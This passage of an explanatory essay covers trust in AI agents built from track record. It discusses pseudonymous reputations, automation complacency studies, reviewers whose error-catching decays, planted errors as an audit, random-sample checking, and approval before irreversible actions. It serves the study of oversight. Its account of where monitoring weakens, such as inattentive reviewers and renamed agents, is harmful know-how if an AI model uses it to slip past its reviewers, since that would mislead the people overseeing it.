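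Reputation also needs a lasting identity. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick showed that when people in online markets can easily take a new name, others have to distrust newcomers, because a newcomer may be a cheat starting again. A developer can easily rename an agent or put a new model behind a trusted name, so a reputation would have to belong to a model version and its set-up.

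### When nothing goes wrong for a while

A fictional scene in Military Strategy Magazine illustrates how a run of successes can sway a person's judgement. A NATO officer has 60 seconds to approve an AI system's recommendation to fire. After twenty years' service, her instinct is that she is facing a trap, but the system has been right all week, which inclines her to agree. A week of engagements is far too small a sample to show that the system rarely fails.

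Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993) found experimental evidence for this pull. They had volunteers track a target and manage fuel in a simulated cockpit, while an automatic system dealt with engine faults and sometimes missed one. Volunteers caught about a third of the missed faults when the system's reliability was constant, and about four fifths when it alternated between high and low. Constant reliability made people watch less closely, even though the system kept missing faults.

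Inattentive reviewers can also mislead a board that relies on their records. Suppose an agent makes ten errors in every 1,000 tasks. A fresh reviewer catches nine of them, but after a few quiet months the same reviewer catches only five. Logged errors have fallen by nearly half, although the agent has not changed. An organisation can test for this by planting errors in the work, as airport security managers insert false images of weapons into X-ray scans. If the reviewer catches only half of the planted errors, the agent probably made about ten errors for every five logged.

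Supporters of wider latitude make a strong argument that nobody can learn how an agent works in a particular organisation without letting it work there, just as a commander who makes every decision for a lieutenant never finds out how the lieutenant decides. Utah's trial of prescription renewals and Waymo's driverless miles both produced evidence that no earlier test had supplied. Withholding latitude also has drawbacks. Search argues that if the Air Force will not give its new aircraft latitude, it should buy more remote-controlled drones and missiles instead.

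The reply justifies supervised use, but a month without incident is still not good evidence. A board should count the tasks an agent has done, note how varied they were, and log the agent's original proposals as well as any corrections. It can then stop reviewing every instance of a task and check a random sample instead. Suppose an agent does 100 tasks a day and a reviewer checks five of them, recognising every error. If the agent starts to fail on 10 per cent of its tasks, the reviewer has a 97 per cent chance of finding an error within a week. If it starts to fail on 1 per cent, the chance is 78 per cent within a month. Such checks suit work that somebody can correct afterwards. Before an action that nobody can undo, the agent has to wait for approval, however long it has gone without a mistake.
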